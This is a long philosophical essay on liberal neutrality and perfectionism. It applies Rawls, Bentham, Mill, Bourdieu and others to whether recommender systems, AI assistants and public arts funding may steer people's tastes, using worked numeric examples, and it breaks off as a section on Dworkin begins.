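# Liberal neutrality and perfectionism in AI systems that shape people's tastes

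## Neutrality, perfectionism and systems that shape taste

Liberal neutrality is the view that a government should not favor some citizens' ideas of a good life over others. Perfectionism is the rival view that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that institutions may promote the better ones. Philosophers developed both views with the state in mind, often in arguments about religion, education and public money for the arts. The same disagreement now arises over software that can change people's tastes as well as serve them. This includes recommender systems, which select and order songs, videos or posts for each user, and AI assistants that people ask for suggestions.

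A listener finishes a pop song, and her streaming service must play something next. It can play a similar song, which she will very likely enjoy, or a string quartet, which she may well skip tonight but might come to love after several hearings.

A designer who has the service play the similar song assumes that the listener's present taste is the right guide and that her listening history reflects it fairly. Neither assumption is obviously true. She could only choose from music she had come across, and if the service supplied most of it, the service partly shaped that history. A designer who prefers the quartet assumes that somebody can forecast what she would come to love, and that her later pleasure would make up for ten dull minutes now. He can prefer it without thinking quartets are better than pop songs, as long as he expects her to enjoy them more by next spring. But he might also think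 quartets are better music and worth her time even if she never warms to them, which is a judgment about the music's value rather than a forecast of her enjoyment.

### What perfectionists claim

A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living, including which pursuits and pleasures matter. John Rawls (1985), in *Justice As Fairness*, says it normally includes ends that a person wants for their own sake, attachments to other people and loyalties to groups, and a religious, philosophical or moral outlook that gives these their significance. A taste is only a lasting disposition to enjoy or value some kinds of thing more than others. A band singer's liking for pop may be closely connected to her conception of the good, but someone who just plays pop while cooking could probably lose the liking without changing her view of life.

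Rawls also holds that people can form and revise their conceptions of the good, and that they keep the same standing as citizens when they do. So a change in what someone cares about does not in itself harm them. But Rawls describes revision on reasonable and rational grounds, and a playlist that drifts without the listener noticing hardly gives them such grounds.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists hold that the value of good things does not come from people desiring or enjoying them. If a quartet is worth hearing, it is worth hearing even for a listener who is bored by it. Some perfectionists, following Aristotle, ground such judgements in the development of human nature, and must then explain which human capacities are central. Others list goods, such as friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience,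 and must explain why these are on the list and others are not.

A perfectionist need not prefer the quartet. He may believe that there are many good ways to live that reason cannot rank against one another, and that pop and chamber music both have a place in them. The philosopher Steven Wall has formulated a restricted principle of neutrality for perfectionists, under which a state that promotes the good should support such unrankable ideals evenhandedly. But a perfectionist cannot say that every way of spending an evening is equally good so long as somebody likes it.

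Political perfectionism holds that some ways of living are better than others and that institutions may promote the better ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential recent critics of perfectionist politics grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some lives are better, but argue that a state would act illegitimately if it acted on that judgement. A critic can therefore rank Beethoven's late quartets above anything in the charts and still consistently object to a ministry or company that promotes the quartets. Rawls and Ronald Dworkin are the best-known defenders of state neutrality, and Joseph Raz is the best-known defender of political perfectionism.

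Some political perfectionists hold that the state may promote good lives, others that it must. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, thinks perfectionists have often left unclear which they mean, and defends the duty. In the listener's case, a permission would let a service try playing her the quartet, while a duty would make it wrong for the service to only ever play her more pop.

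### Neutral in what respect?

Richard Arneson, in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003), describes neutrality as religious tolerance extended to every controversy about the good life. This conveys the general idea but doesn't specify what has to be neutral. The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), divides state action into three parts, which are the state's intentions, the policy it adopts and the policy's effects. Neutrality can apply to any of them.

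A state breaks neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. If we treat different kinds of music as rival conceptions of the good, a music service breaks this requirement when it plays a listener a quartet because chamber music is finer, but not when it plays the same quartet because it expects her to keep her subscription longer.

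A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. Suppose the service pays lower royalties on quartets and tries to give the listener a taste for them to save money. Its final goal is neutral between kinds of music, but the plan works only if quartets gain a listener at the expense of pop. Whether the service's aim counts as neutral therefore depends on whether one considers only the final goal or also the means. According to Tahzib, the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer considers both, so he would presumably fault the service. Tahzib objects that people can intend a means without intending all its effects. A state might require school prayers for the sake of social peace, and if the prayers put a whole generation off religion, none of the legislators' intentions would have failed. The objection has less force in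 the case of the service, because the change in taste is itself the means.

A test of neutrality based only on reasons is easy to pass. Tahzib borrows from Kramer the example of Convivia, an imaginary country that makes Buddhism its official religion purely to keep the civil peace. The justification is neutral, but hardly anyone would call the country neutral about religion. Commercial firms also pass the test easily, since the pursuit of revenue does not, on its face, rank one way of life above another.

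One might therefore judge neutrality by a policy's effects. Patten says a state violates neutrality of effect when a policy makes some conception of the good more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and no other policies do the same for its rivals. Almost everyone in the debate rejects this requirement as impossibly strong, because any law or institution will help some ways of life more than others. Rawls gave it up as impracticable. Patten points out that even the basic liberties fail it, because dull and unpopular ways of life are harder to sustain under them than under a regime that locks people into those ways of life.

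For a system that ranks, neutrality is difficult in principle as well as in practice, because whatever fills the next slot gets a hearing that everything else does not. Offering nothing would also favour pop, since it would leave the listener's existing taste undisturbed. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either, because other rules look just as impartial and give very different results. If the catalogue held ninety-nine pop songs for every quartet, a random shuffle would give quartets one slot in a hundred, while strict alternation would give them one in two.

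Calling either of them the neutral one requires a baseline for measuring results, and Tahzib shows that the candidates are poor. Equality seems to require the state to even out the number of adherents of each faith. Existing shares may themselves be the result of past policies that favoured one side. A listener's history is an especially clear case of the same problem if the service chose most of what is in it. Tahzib concludes only that strict equality of results is hopeless, not that results are irrelevant. Policies can still add up to a public culture closely aligned with one worldview, and he thinks an account of neutrality should be able to find fault with that. A service likewise cannot avoid tilting its users' listening, but the degree of tilt can vary greatly.

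As a replacement, Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to be equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good, however they then fare. His example is a public field that a local authority opens to any team sport. Softball players benefit at once. The few people who want to play cricket cannot find enough players for a game, but the authority has treated them no worse. A service that scores every track by one formula is somewhat like that field. But the authority does not decide who plays next by forecasting which sport will draw a crowd, and adopting a formula that does so is a choice whose winners are known in advance.

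Perfectionists use the failure of neutrality of effect to defend deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes George Sher's argument that because every government unavoidably shapes its citizens' preferences by non-rational means, doing so deliberately does not further reduce their autonomy, meaning their authorship of their own lives. Against this, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that deliberately changing people's options insults them by treating them as unable to decide on the merits. Sher's argument does not answer this objection, because the insult depends on the intention. His argument also seems to assume that intended and unintended influence are about equally strong. That assumption may be roughly true of tax codes, but it is much less safe for software that can try thousands of sequences of songs and keep the ones that work.

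### How a recommender chooses

The disagreement about the quartet matters in practice because recommenders have room to act on it, and it is fairly easy to see where.

Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course for developers, describes a common design. The system first selects candidates, which at YouTube, according to Google, cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A model then predicts a score for each candidate, and the system ranks them by score to fill the ten or so places on the screen. It often adjusts the final order for freshness or diversity (how much the items differ from one another). The user plays, skips or ignores what she sees, and the system learns from her response before choosing again.

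The objective, the quantity that the system is built to make as large as possible, enters at the scoring step. The social network X gives a public example. It released the code of its main feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported, and X (2026) updated it on May 15. A model predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post in various ways, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions:

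score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each p is the predicted chance of one kind of response, and each w is the weight the company gives it. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so the model makes the predictions on its own. But the company must still choose the weights, because the predicted chances do not determine how much a reply is worth relative to a click.

An invented example shows how much the weights affect the ranking. Suppose the model gives the listener an 80% chance of finishing the pop song and a 2% chance of saving it to her library, against 30% and 10% for the quartet. If finishing and saving each have a weight of 1, the pop song wins by 0.82 to 0.40. If the weight on saving rises to 10, the quartet wins by 1.3 to 1.0. The two tie when that weight is 6.25. The listener, the music and the accuracy of the predictions are the same in both cases. The Knight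 First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written after an earlier release of code by the same network, notes that platforms adjust such weights frequently.

The designer of a recommender system has to choose what it optimises for. Google's *Scoring* warns developers that a careless choice of scoring function can favour click-bait or overly long content. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, point out that before a system can "find good items", someone must specify the range of options, what counts as a good recommendation and how to measure success. A shop may measure success by purchases, while a news site that wants relevance may use clicks as a proxy. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, add that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids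 the bad without defining the good, since a rule against false news gives no guidance on which true stories to select. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as good, but that decision does not in itself amount to perfectionism, because they can define a good recommendation as whatever the user would ask for, without ranking any way of life above another.

A listener's taste may change in the last step, when the system learns from her response. If the service plays a pop song and she finishes it, the model raises its estimate of how much she likes pop, and the next batch of candidates contains more of it. Her taste may then move as familiar styles grow on her and unfamiliar ones come to sound stranger. This is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the system has partly caused. Alternatively, her taste may stay the same while the service's estimate of it narrows, because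 it gets no feedback on music it never plays, and the two cases look alike in the logs.

How often real recommenders change people's preferences is a hard empirical question. Milano and colleagues state that recommenders shape preferences, but as a premise of their ethical survey, not as an experimental finding. Stray and colleagues stress how difficult it is to separate a recommender's effects from those of everything else that people watch, make and share across several platforms. The effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Designers must choose the system's weights whether or not they believe in the effect, and those who do believe in it know that their choice may alter the tastes the system is supposed to serve.

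### Value, authority and means

The cases in this dispute, from opera subsidies to video feeds, depend on three questions: whether some tastes are better than others, who may act on that judgement, and by what means.

It matters who is shaping people's tastes, because the classic arguments concern governments, which can tax and punish. Patten holds that governments have a general reason of fairness to be neutral, and that this reason does not apply in the same way to individuals. A friend who urges a listener to try a quartet does her no wrong. A streaming company differs from a government because the listener can cancel her subscription, whereas she has to pay taxes, and it differs from a friend because it chooses music for millions of people at once.

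The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that governments can promote the good without coercion, for example by subsidising art. A music service can use even gentler methods. It can play a string quartet first and still let the listener skip it, which is a nudge, a change in presentation that predictably alters choices without removing options or making them much more expensive or difficult to choose. It can also ask her whether she would like to hear something unfamiliar, or give quartets more weight in its recommendations without telling her. Whether steering her is paternalistic depends on the motive. It is paternalism if the service steers her for her own good because it thinks she would choose badly, but not if it plays quartets so that the art survives, even though she would hear the same recording.

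The first question is whether any taste is better than another. If none is, the designer of an AI system can still recommend a quartet to a listener because he predicts she will enjoy it, but neither he nor a minister of culture has a better taste to promote.

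## Push-pin and poetry: are some pleasures better than others?

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism, held that one innocent taste is better than another only if it brings more pleasure or prevents more pain. Utilitarians judge acts and policies by how far they promote happiness, which Bentham took to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain. In *The Rationale of Reward*, he argued that poetry, music and even heraldry are worth exactly as much as the pleasure they yield, and that any other ranking of them is fanciful. He applied the same standard to push-pin, a children's game in which players flick pins across one another's. "Prejudice apart, the game of push-pin is of equal value with" music and poetry, he wrote, and if it gives more pleasure it is worth more than either.

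Most people know the remark in a form that Bentham did not use. John Stuart Mill, who grew up as a follower of Bentham and later criticised him, quotes it in an essay on him as "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry", without naming the book it comes from. The Classical Utilitarianism Web Site's edition of that book, *The Rationale of Reward*, calls this misquotation charitable. In Mill's version Bentham claims only that equal amounts of pleasure are equally good, whereas in the original he says that push-pin may be better than poetry and gives reasons why it might be.

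Even the original wording is not purely Bentham's. *Bentham and the Arts* (Julius, Quinn and Schofield, 2020) traces the passage to manuscripts of the 1770s, which Étienne Dumont turned into a French book in 1811 and Richard Smith translated into English in 1825. An argument that depends on a single word of the passage is therefore risky.

Bentham's first reason is that everybody can play push-pin, while only a few people relish music and poetry. He adds that push-pin is always innocent, unlike poetry. In his view, a poet has to see everything through a coloured medium and make his readers do the same, so he deals in fictions and plays on people's passions and prejudices. Bentham recalls that the Russian minister Potemkin liked to play solitaire, and thinks this was far better for him than reading the *Iliad*, which might have stirred up passions that only bloodshed can satisfy.

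Bentham thought the arts kept people from drink, slander and gambling, and he gave them much of the credit for the existence of a party opposed to war. His target was critics. Joseph Addison had ridiculed acrostics, puppet shows and poems in the shape of eggs. Bentham thought that readers who gave in to Addison lost some of their pleasures, while those who held out earned the contempt of their friends. He would call a taste good only if the activity brought some benefit beyond its pleasure, and bad only if it tended to do harm. To answer him, anyone who wants to improve other people's taste has to show that a person talked out of enjoying puppet shows gains at least as much as she loses.

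### Adding up a game and a poem

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham lists seven things that determine the value of a pleasure. Four belong to the pleasure itself: its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it will come). Fecundity is the chance that more pleasures will follow, and purity is the chance that pains will not. The seventh, extent, is the number of people affected. To judge an act, one subtracts the pains from the pleasures for each person affected, then adds up the results.

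Suppose twenty people in a village schoolroom have half an hour to fill, and can either play push-pin or hear someone read a long poem. Four love poetry and the rest find it boring. Propinquity, or how soon a pleasure arrives, makes no difference because either activity would start at once. The other figures are invented, including a small deduction from the poem's score for the passions and prejudices that Bentham feared it would stir up.

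| Measure | Push-pin | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity (units of pleasure a minute) | 2 | 5 |
| Duration (minutes) | 30 | 30 |
| Certainty | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected pleasure at the time | 54 | 135 |
| Fecundity (later pleasures) | +4 | +60 |
| Purity (later pains) | −3 | −15 |
| Value to each person who enjoys it | 55 | 180 |
| Extent | 20 enjoy it | 4 enjoy it, 16 lose 5 each |
| Total | 1,100 | 640 |

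The game wins easily because more people can enjoy it, even though each poetry lover would get more than three times as much from the poem. If seven of the twenty loved poetry, the poem would win by 1,195 to 1,100. So Bentham's method does not require treating tastes as fixed. A Benthamite might want to teach three more villagers to like poetry, provided the lessons were not too tedious, without thinking poetry finer than push-pin.

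Intensity is the weak point, because Bentham's list gives no unit for it. A clock can measure duration, but the 2 and the 5 in the table are no better than guesses. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before every moral judgement.

### Mill's reply

Mill answers in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, first published in 1861. He agrees with Bentham that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Critics had called this a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill replies that the critics are the ones who insult human beings, because their charge assumes that people can enjoy only what pigs can.

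Mill says that earlier utilitarians mostly defended mental pleasures for their side benefits, such as lasting longer, costing less and carrying fewer risks. Bentham's list already covers these advantages. Mill thinks this argument succeeded, but that utilitarians could also have said that some kinds of pleasure are better simply as pleasures. He finds it absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when we judge everything else by quality as well.

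To decide which of two pleasures is better, Mill turns to people who have experienced both. He argues that one is more desirable if all or almost all of them decidedly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to. They may even place it so far above the other that they would choose it despite its bringing more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they could enjoy. The difference in quality is then so large that quantity hardly matters.

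The philosopher Dale Miller, in *Mill's Utopian Utilitarianism*, thinks readers often confuse these two tests. On his reading, the basic test compares equal amounts of two pleasures, where the amount is intensity multiplied by duration, and passing it is enough to show higher quality. Only vastly better pleasures pass the any-amount test. Even these are not infinitely better, because a person can enjoy only so much of anything in one life. If they were, Miller points out, one extra experience of the highest pleasure would be worth having even if it meant that nobody felt any physical sexual pleasure for a billion years.

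Mill takes it as a fact that the judges, who know both kinds of pleasure, prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if persuaded that fools are more satisfied with their lot. A fool may disagree, but he knows only his own side of the question. Mill also distinguishes happiness from contentment, since a person with larger capacities may be less satisfied and still happier than someone who wants little and is easily satisfied.

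In the schoolroom, the poem would win by 1,420 to 1,100 if its pleasures counted double for quality. But ranking poetry above push-pin doesn't show that its pleasures should count double. Mill's judges would also have to say how many games they would trade for a poem, and he does give them this job. According to *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* (2009), Mill uses the preference of experienced judges both to test quality and to weigh it against quantity.

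### Can we trust the judges?

People often seem to choose the lower pleasure when they could have the higher one. The philosopher Steven Hales gives the example of friends who would take a can of Budweiser over a snifter of a far more elaborate ale. Mill replies that some of these people don't know the better pleasure well enough to judge. Others know it is better but give in to a more immediate one, as people do when they ruin their health. Still others have lost the ability to enjoy it. Mill compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant, which soon dies in most young people if their work and company do not keep it alive.

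Each of these replies is true of some people. Together, though, they let Mill explain away any counterexample, since he can always say that a person who prefers push-pin is ignorant or weak or has lost the capacity for anything better. To avoid this, he must identify competent judges without looking at what they prefer. He might count anyone who has enjoyed several poems in the last month and can explain what she liked about them. If she then calmly chooses push-pin, her choice must count as evidence against poetry. Mill doubted that such people existed, but he did not investigate.

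Mill's judges must know the lower pleasure as well as the higher one. He assumes that Socrates understands the fool's side of the question, but a professor who has tried push-pin once can't have much idea of what a devoted player gets out of it.

Hales's example counts less against the any-amount test, because choosing a drink for one evening does not mean giving up a kind of pleasure for good. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures*, observes that many people who know both pleasures would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of coffee or wine. Those same people may well spend most evenings drinking wine rather than reading philosophy. A music service that records only what a listener chose each night therefore has rather poor evidence about which music she would refuse to give up.

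When competent judges disagree, Mill says that the majority's verdict must be final, since there is nobody else to ask. Vergara defends him by pointing out that we rely on the same kind of testimony about quantity. For example, to learn which brand of chewing gum keeps its flavour longest, we ask people who have chewed them. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because we can check the chewers' reports with a watch but have no comparable instrument for quality. A bare majority also falls well short of the "all or almost all" that Mill requires when he introduces the test.

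Miller offers a more useful reading, on which the judges' preferences are the only available evidence of a pleasure's quality but do not define it. A vote of fifty-five to forty-five would then be weak evidence, and it would be sensible to say that we do not know which pleasure is better. This makes Mill's view easier to believe but less decisive, because judges who know music well may agree that they would not give up all of it for any amount of ice cream and still divide evenly over two composers.

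It is unclear whether Mill's ranking of pleasures places string quartets above pop songs. He puts the pleasures of the intellect, the feelings, the imagination and the moral sentiments above those of mere sensation. But a pop song appeals to feeling and imagination, and even push-pin takes some skill. According to Miller, Mill thought that art gives its higher pleasures by suggesting ideas, such as infinity, in a purer form than anything in our experience. That might favour a late Beethoven quartet over a jingle, but someone would have to judge each piece separately, and some songs would do well.

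### Training and class

Judges who do agree may agree because they went to the same sort of school. Spending ten years learning to read poetry changes a person. She may have learned to notice a pleasure that was there all along, or she may have learned to like whatever her teachers admired.

In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) offers some support for both interpretations. He compares looking at a painting or listening to music with deciphering a code. Someone who doesn't know the code feels lost in a chaos of sounds or colours, which is a good reason not to ask them to judge. But people learn the code at home and in school, where they almost inevitably also learn which works their parents and teachers respect.

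Mill could accept most of this. According to Miller, Mill explained the pleasures of art by associations that people form through experience, so he already thought of them as acquired. A pleasure is no less real because somebody had to learn it. But acquired tastes make pleasures hard to compare. If people come to prefer whichever of chess or poetry they have practised for ten years, their preferences mainly reflect their training. To learn more, we would have to find people equally trained in both. The same doubt applies to a recommender that gives a user a new taste and then treats her satisfaction as proof that the taste was worth having.

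Mill's own youth is slight evidence for his view. According to *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, he fully accepted the Benthamite system, including its contempt for poetry, until he looked into Pope's *Essay on Man*, which strongly affected his imagination even though its opinions repelled him. His preference for poetry went against his training. But he was only one boy, and an unusually well-read one, and the story comes from his own later recollection.

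Bourdieu's more damaging claim is that ranking pleasures is a way of ranking people. Drawing on surveys, including French studies from the 1960s of photography and museum visitors, he reports that cultural preferences are closely linked to education and, after that, to social origin. He argues that the habit of attending to a work's form and ignoring its use comes from a life free of pressing material needs. Working-class people, in his account, expect a picture to serve a purpose and judge it accordingly. When educated people dismiss easy or "vulgar" enjoyment, they also affirm their superiority to those who like it and make social differences seem deserved, whether or not they intend to. *Classes and Classifications* (Bourdieu 1979), an extract from the conclusion of *Distinction*, describes taste as working below the level of consciousness. Even if Mill's judges were sincere and unanimous,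 their verdict might therefore reflect their class rather than the quality of the pleasures.

Mill would also predict the link with education, so it does not show which explanation is right. If the higher pleasures take training, and some classes get much more training than others, the well-schooled will prefer poetry even if poetry really is better. A preference with a snobbish origin may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence of quality, because people brought up to admire quartets would admire them whether or not they deserved it. Separating a work's reputation from the experience of it would help test the two explanations. Bourdieu's would gain support if judges lost interest in a piece once they learned that a despised composer had written it, and Mill's would gain support if they kept their preference when they knew nothing of the piece's reputation.

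Miller's account of Mill partly answers the charge of snobbery. Mill thought the higher faculties were poorly developed in every class of Victorian society, and his elite excluded most people his contemporaries would have called cultivated. He also held that virtually everyone could develop these faculties and lead a genuinely happy life, and he wanted society to make this possible. So he did not mean his ranking of pleasures to justify the existing social order, but this does not show that the ranking is correct. If the judges had mistaken the habits of their class for higher pleasures, universal education would teach everyone the same mistake.

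### What is left of the quarrel

Bentham and Mill are closer than the slogan about push-pin suggests. Vergara argues that Bentham was discussing the value of the arts to society, and Mill the value of pleasures to the individual. Both could then be right about the schoolroom, where the poem is worth more to each poetry lover and the game is worth more to the twenty people together. Vergara also thinks Mill objected only to what earlier utilitarians emphasized, since Mill does not accuse them of denying that mental pleasures are better as pleasures. Mill says that his father, James Mill, rated intellectual enjoyments above all others even apart from their later benefits, and that music was Bentham's favourite amusement throughout life. Julius and colleagues add that Bentham thought music had a special connection with virtue, because its notes resemble the sounds people make to express sympathy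 and affection.

Vergara is less convincing when he says there is no serious reason to think that Bentham ignored quality. He relies heavily on the absence of the word "quantity" from the push-pin passage, but that passage reached English readers through a French edition. He also cites Bentham's remarks on the "quality" of punishments, such as the special power of some punishments to reform people who commit particular offences. These remarks show that Bentham noticed differences in kind among pains, but not that he thought one pleasure better than another when both were equally great and had equally good consequences. Julius and colleagues find a real disagreement here, since for Bentham calling something good taste can mean only that it gives pleasure.

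Bentham and Mill disagree less in practice than their words suggest. Both could recommend a poem to someone who would come to enjoy it more than push-pin. Mill could also recommend it to someone who would enjoy it less, if he thought the pleasure was of a better kind.

If Mill's judges can tell which pleasures are better, a sensible person might take their verdict as good advice and give poetry a fair trial. But the verdict would not by itself justify anyone else in steering her towards poetry. Mill's judges compared the two pleasures for themselves, while a person steered by others may lose the pleasures Bentham worried about and never acquire the new ones. Even a perfectionist like Raz, who wants governments to make valuable options available, needs more than a ranking of pleasures to justify steering people. Bentham thought a rich country had no need to spend public money on the arts of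 amusement, because the people who enjoyed them would pay. Someone who sides with Mill about poetry still has to explain why people who prefer push-pin should help pay for it.

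## Public money for opera: the case for neutrality

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 taxpayers, the council gives the local opera house £2 million a year, or £20 from each of them. Only 5,000 people ever go. A taxpayer who prefers football asks why she should pay, and a councillor, drawing on Mill, tells her that opera is the better pleasure. She might believe him and still not see why she should pay for other people to enjoy it.

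The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought the councillor could answer the taxpayer. According to The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009), he argued that art's intrinsic value gives even a selfish philistine a reason to support it, because the argument appeals to attitudes worth having, whether or not she has them. The article also reports Richard Manning's objections that Feinberg neither showed that art's aesthetic value is intrinsically valuable nor answered the taxpayer's original complaint. She holds that people should pay for what benefits them, and on this view opera's intrinsic value has no bearing on that.

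Rawls sides with the football fan, though he concedes much of the councillor's case. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he says that people can obviously compare the intrinsic value of different works, and that one person's work is very often superior to another's beyond question. His case against the subsidy therefore does not depend on Bentham being right about push-pin.

### Choosing principles without knowing one's own tastes

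Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose in the original position, an imagined situation in which nobody knows their place in society or their conception of the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they do know general facts about psychology, economics and politics, and that they choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice. The list includes the principle of perfection, which in its strict form requires society to arrange its institutions to maximise human excellence in art, science and culture. Rawls argues against this principle roughly as follows.

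1. Each person knows that she may have religious, moral or cultural commitments that she cannot put at risk, but she does not know what they are.
2. The people choosing share no conception of the good, so they have no agreed standard of excellence.
3. A principle of perfection would impose some standard on all of them, and might restrict religious or other liberties in order to achieve more of what the standard ranks highly.
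4. Nobody can tell whether her own commitments would be among those that lost out.
5. Equal liberty would protect her commitments whatever they turned out to be, as long as they left others the same liberty.
6. So everyone would reject the principle of perfection and choose the greatest equal liberty compatible with a like liberty for others.

People in Rawls's original position choose principles without knowing their own talents or beliefs. A person there might turn out to be a soprano, or to belong to a church that considers the theatre sinful, so she would be reckless to accept a principle that let the state close the church for the sake of the opera. The people in this position do agree on a list of primary goods, such as liberties and income, for comparing how well off they are. Rawls says this list is not a rival standard of excellence, because people generally want these goods whatever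 their other aims.

Rawls adds that perfectionism is a poor basis for equal rights. If giving more resources to highly talented people kept producing more excellence, society might maximise excellence by giving a few people far more rights and opportunities than the rest. Equal rights would be safe only if each extra resource added less excellence than the last, and Rawls sees little reason to expect that. Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts a much milder inequality for the sake of excellence. He thinks a society should foster the best as well as spread what is merely good enough, and that this means making use of natural inequalities and separating levels of education.

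All this counts heavily against strict perfectionism, but the case for funding opera requires only a modest version, in which excellence is one consideration among several. A £20 tax does not threaten anyone's religious freedom. Someone in the original position might even welcome a small, capped tax for the arts, since she would lose £20 if she disliked opera and might gain far more if she loved it. Rawls admits that such moderate views are not easy to argue against.

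He replies that standards of excellence are too imprecise for politics, and that individuals, classes and groups often differ sharply over them. Bourdieu's surveys of taste give this some support. But councils also make imprecise judgements when they choose where to put a park, and nobody thinks they should therefore stop building parks. The stronger objection to the subsidy is that it is unfair. In the passage on opera, Rawls says that the state may not fund it on the grounds that it is intrinsically valuable if doing so imposes a significant expense on people who receive no compensating benefit. Whether £20 is a significant expense depends on the taxpayer's income, and the complaint is most serious if poor residents are paying for rich residents to attend.

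Rawls expects people who love the arts to pursue them as believers pursue a religion, by forming associations and funding these with fees and gifts. He permits taxes for the arts if the taxes help secure equal liberties and serve the long-term interests of the least advantaged. He also gives opera lovers another way to get public money.

### Paying for opera by agreement

Rawls divides the economic work of government among five branches. Four of them keep markets working, maintain employment, guarantee a social minimum, and raise taxes while preventing wealth from becoming too concentrated. The fifth, the exchange branch, handles public spending that justice does not require. It has its own representative body, whose members are right to vote according to their constituents' interests.

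The exchange branch follows a rule that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896. Voters must consider each public expense together with a plan for sharing its cost, and the proposal passes only if they approve it unanimously or nearly so. Wicksell reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, there should be some way to divide the cost that everyone would accept.

Suppose the town's opera-goers would each pay £300 a year, on top of their tickets, to keep the opera house open, and another 30,000 people who never go would each pay £25 because they like living in a town that has one. The rest do not care. These figures are invented.

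| Group | People | Worth to each | Flat tax | Agreed tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera-goers | 5,000 | £300 | £20 | £280 |
| Glad to have it | 30,000 | £25 | £20 | £20 |
| Indifferent | 65,000 | £0 | £20 | £0 |

Both taxes raise £2 million. The flat tax takes £1.3 million of it from people who get nothing in return, while the agreed tax leaves nobody worse off. If the middle group were willing to pay only £10 each, the opera house would be worth £1.8 million to the town, less than the £2 million it costs. No division of the cost could then satisfy everyone, and Wicksell would call the subsidy wasteful.

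Rawls lets citizens support such a proposal for any reason, including the belief that opera is finer than football. They are then applying a perfectionist standard to their own money. He thinks a just society could spend a sizable share of its resources this way.

The scheme would be hard to run. Each person in the middle group has a reason to claim indifference, because she can enjoy having an opera house in town without paying for it. If all 30,000 did so, the opera-goers could offer at most £1.5 million and the house would close, although it is worth £2.25 million to the town. Rawls acknowledges that concealed preferences and unequal bargaining power may prevent a good outcome. He says that the exchange branch taxes no one without his consent, but if near-unanimity meant 98% approval, the council could still tax 2,000 people who had voted against.

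Wicksell's rule also requires a just distribution of income and wealth. Otherwise, a poor music lover who can offer only £5 counts for less than a rich person with a mild interest. Rawls's scheme also depends on citizens knowing how much they value public goods compared with private ones, but someone who has never heard an opera can hardly know how much she values opera. Whether she has heard one may depend on what earlier councils paid for, just as a listener's history may depend on what her music service played.

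### Public reason and ordinary votes

In his later work, Rawls puts more weight on the fact that reasonable people in free societies go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life. This raises a problem of legitimacy, because the state's power to coerce belongs to all citizens together, yet some of them will always reject the beliefs of whoever is using it. He answers that, on the most fundamental questions, citizens should justify the use of this power with reasons that all of them, as free and equal citizens, could accept. He calls such reasoning public reason.

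In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls proposes that citizens debating such questions appeal to what is politically reasonable instead of their doctrines about the whole truth, though he does not ask them to give up those doctrines. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) holds that religions founded on the authority of a church or sacred text, except fundamentalist ones, can support constitutional democracy.

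Public reason governs constitutional essentials, such as political rights and liberties, and matters of basic justice. A citizen should not, for example, argue for giving philosophers extra votes because contemplation is the highest form of life. An arts budget falls under neither heading. In *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, Hume (2024) observes that Rawls became more sympathetic to perfectionist defences of arts funding in his later work. Rawls wrote that once basic justice is in place, a democratic electorate may devote large resources to grand projects in art and science. He also thought legislators could weigh the beauty of nature for its own sake when deciding whether to protect a wilderness. He still preferred political reasons where they were available, and argued that some public funding of museums and performances is vital to a society's sense of itself and its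 history.

On this view, a bare majority in the town could apparently vote for the £20 tax because they think opera is magnificent, whereas the exchange branch requires near-unanimity. The football fan would keep all her basic rights, but she would have to pay the tax.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong rejects Rawls's limit and thinks neutrality should govern every political decision, down to where and when to build a park or a school. Hume gives the argument that stopping at basic rights is arbitrary, since other policies also use state power. Rawls does have a reason to stop there, because losing the right to vote takes away a citizen's equal standing, while being outvoted on opera costs her £20 and she may win next year. But this reason is stronger for one opera house than for an entire cultural budget. If the same third of the town lost every vote on culture for thirty years, they would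 have paid a lot to help build a public life in which they had little part.

### A rich culture without a ranking

Ronald Dworkin tried to show that a state can subsidise art even if it must be neutral about it. In his essay "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), he says that no government should justify spending by assuming that looking at a Titian is more worthwhile than watching football on television. He bases his own defence of subsidy on what he calls the structure of a culture rather than on the particular works in it.

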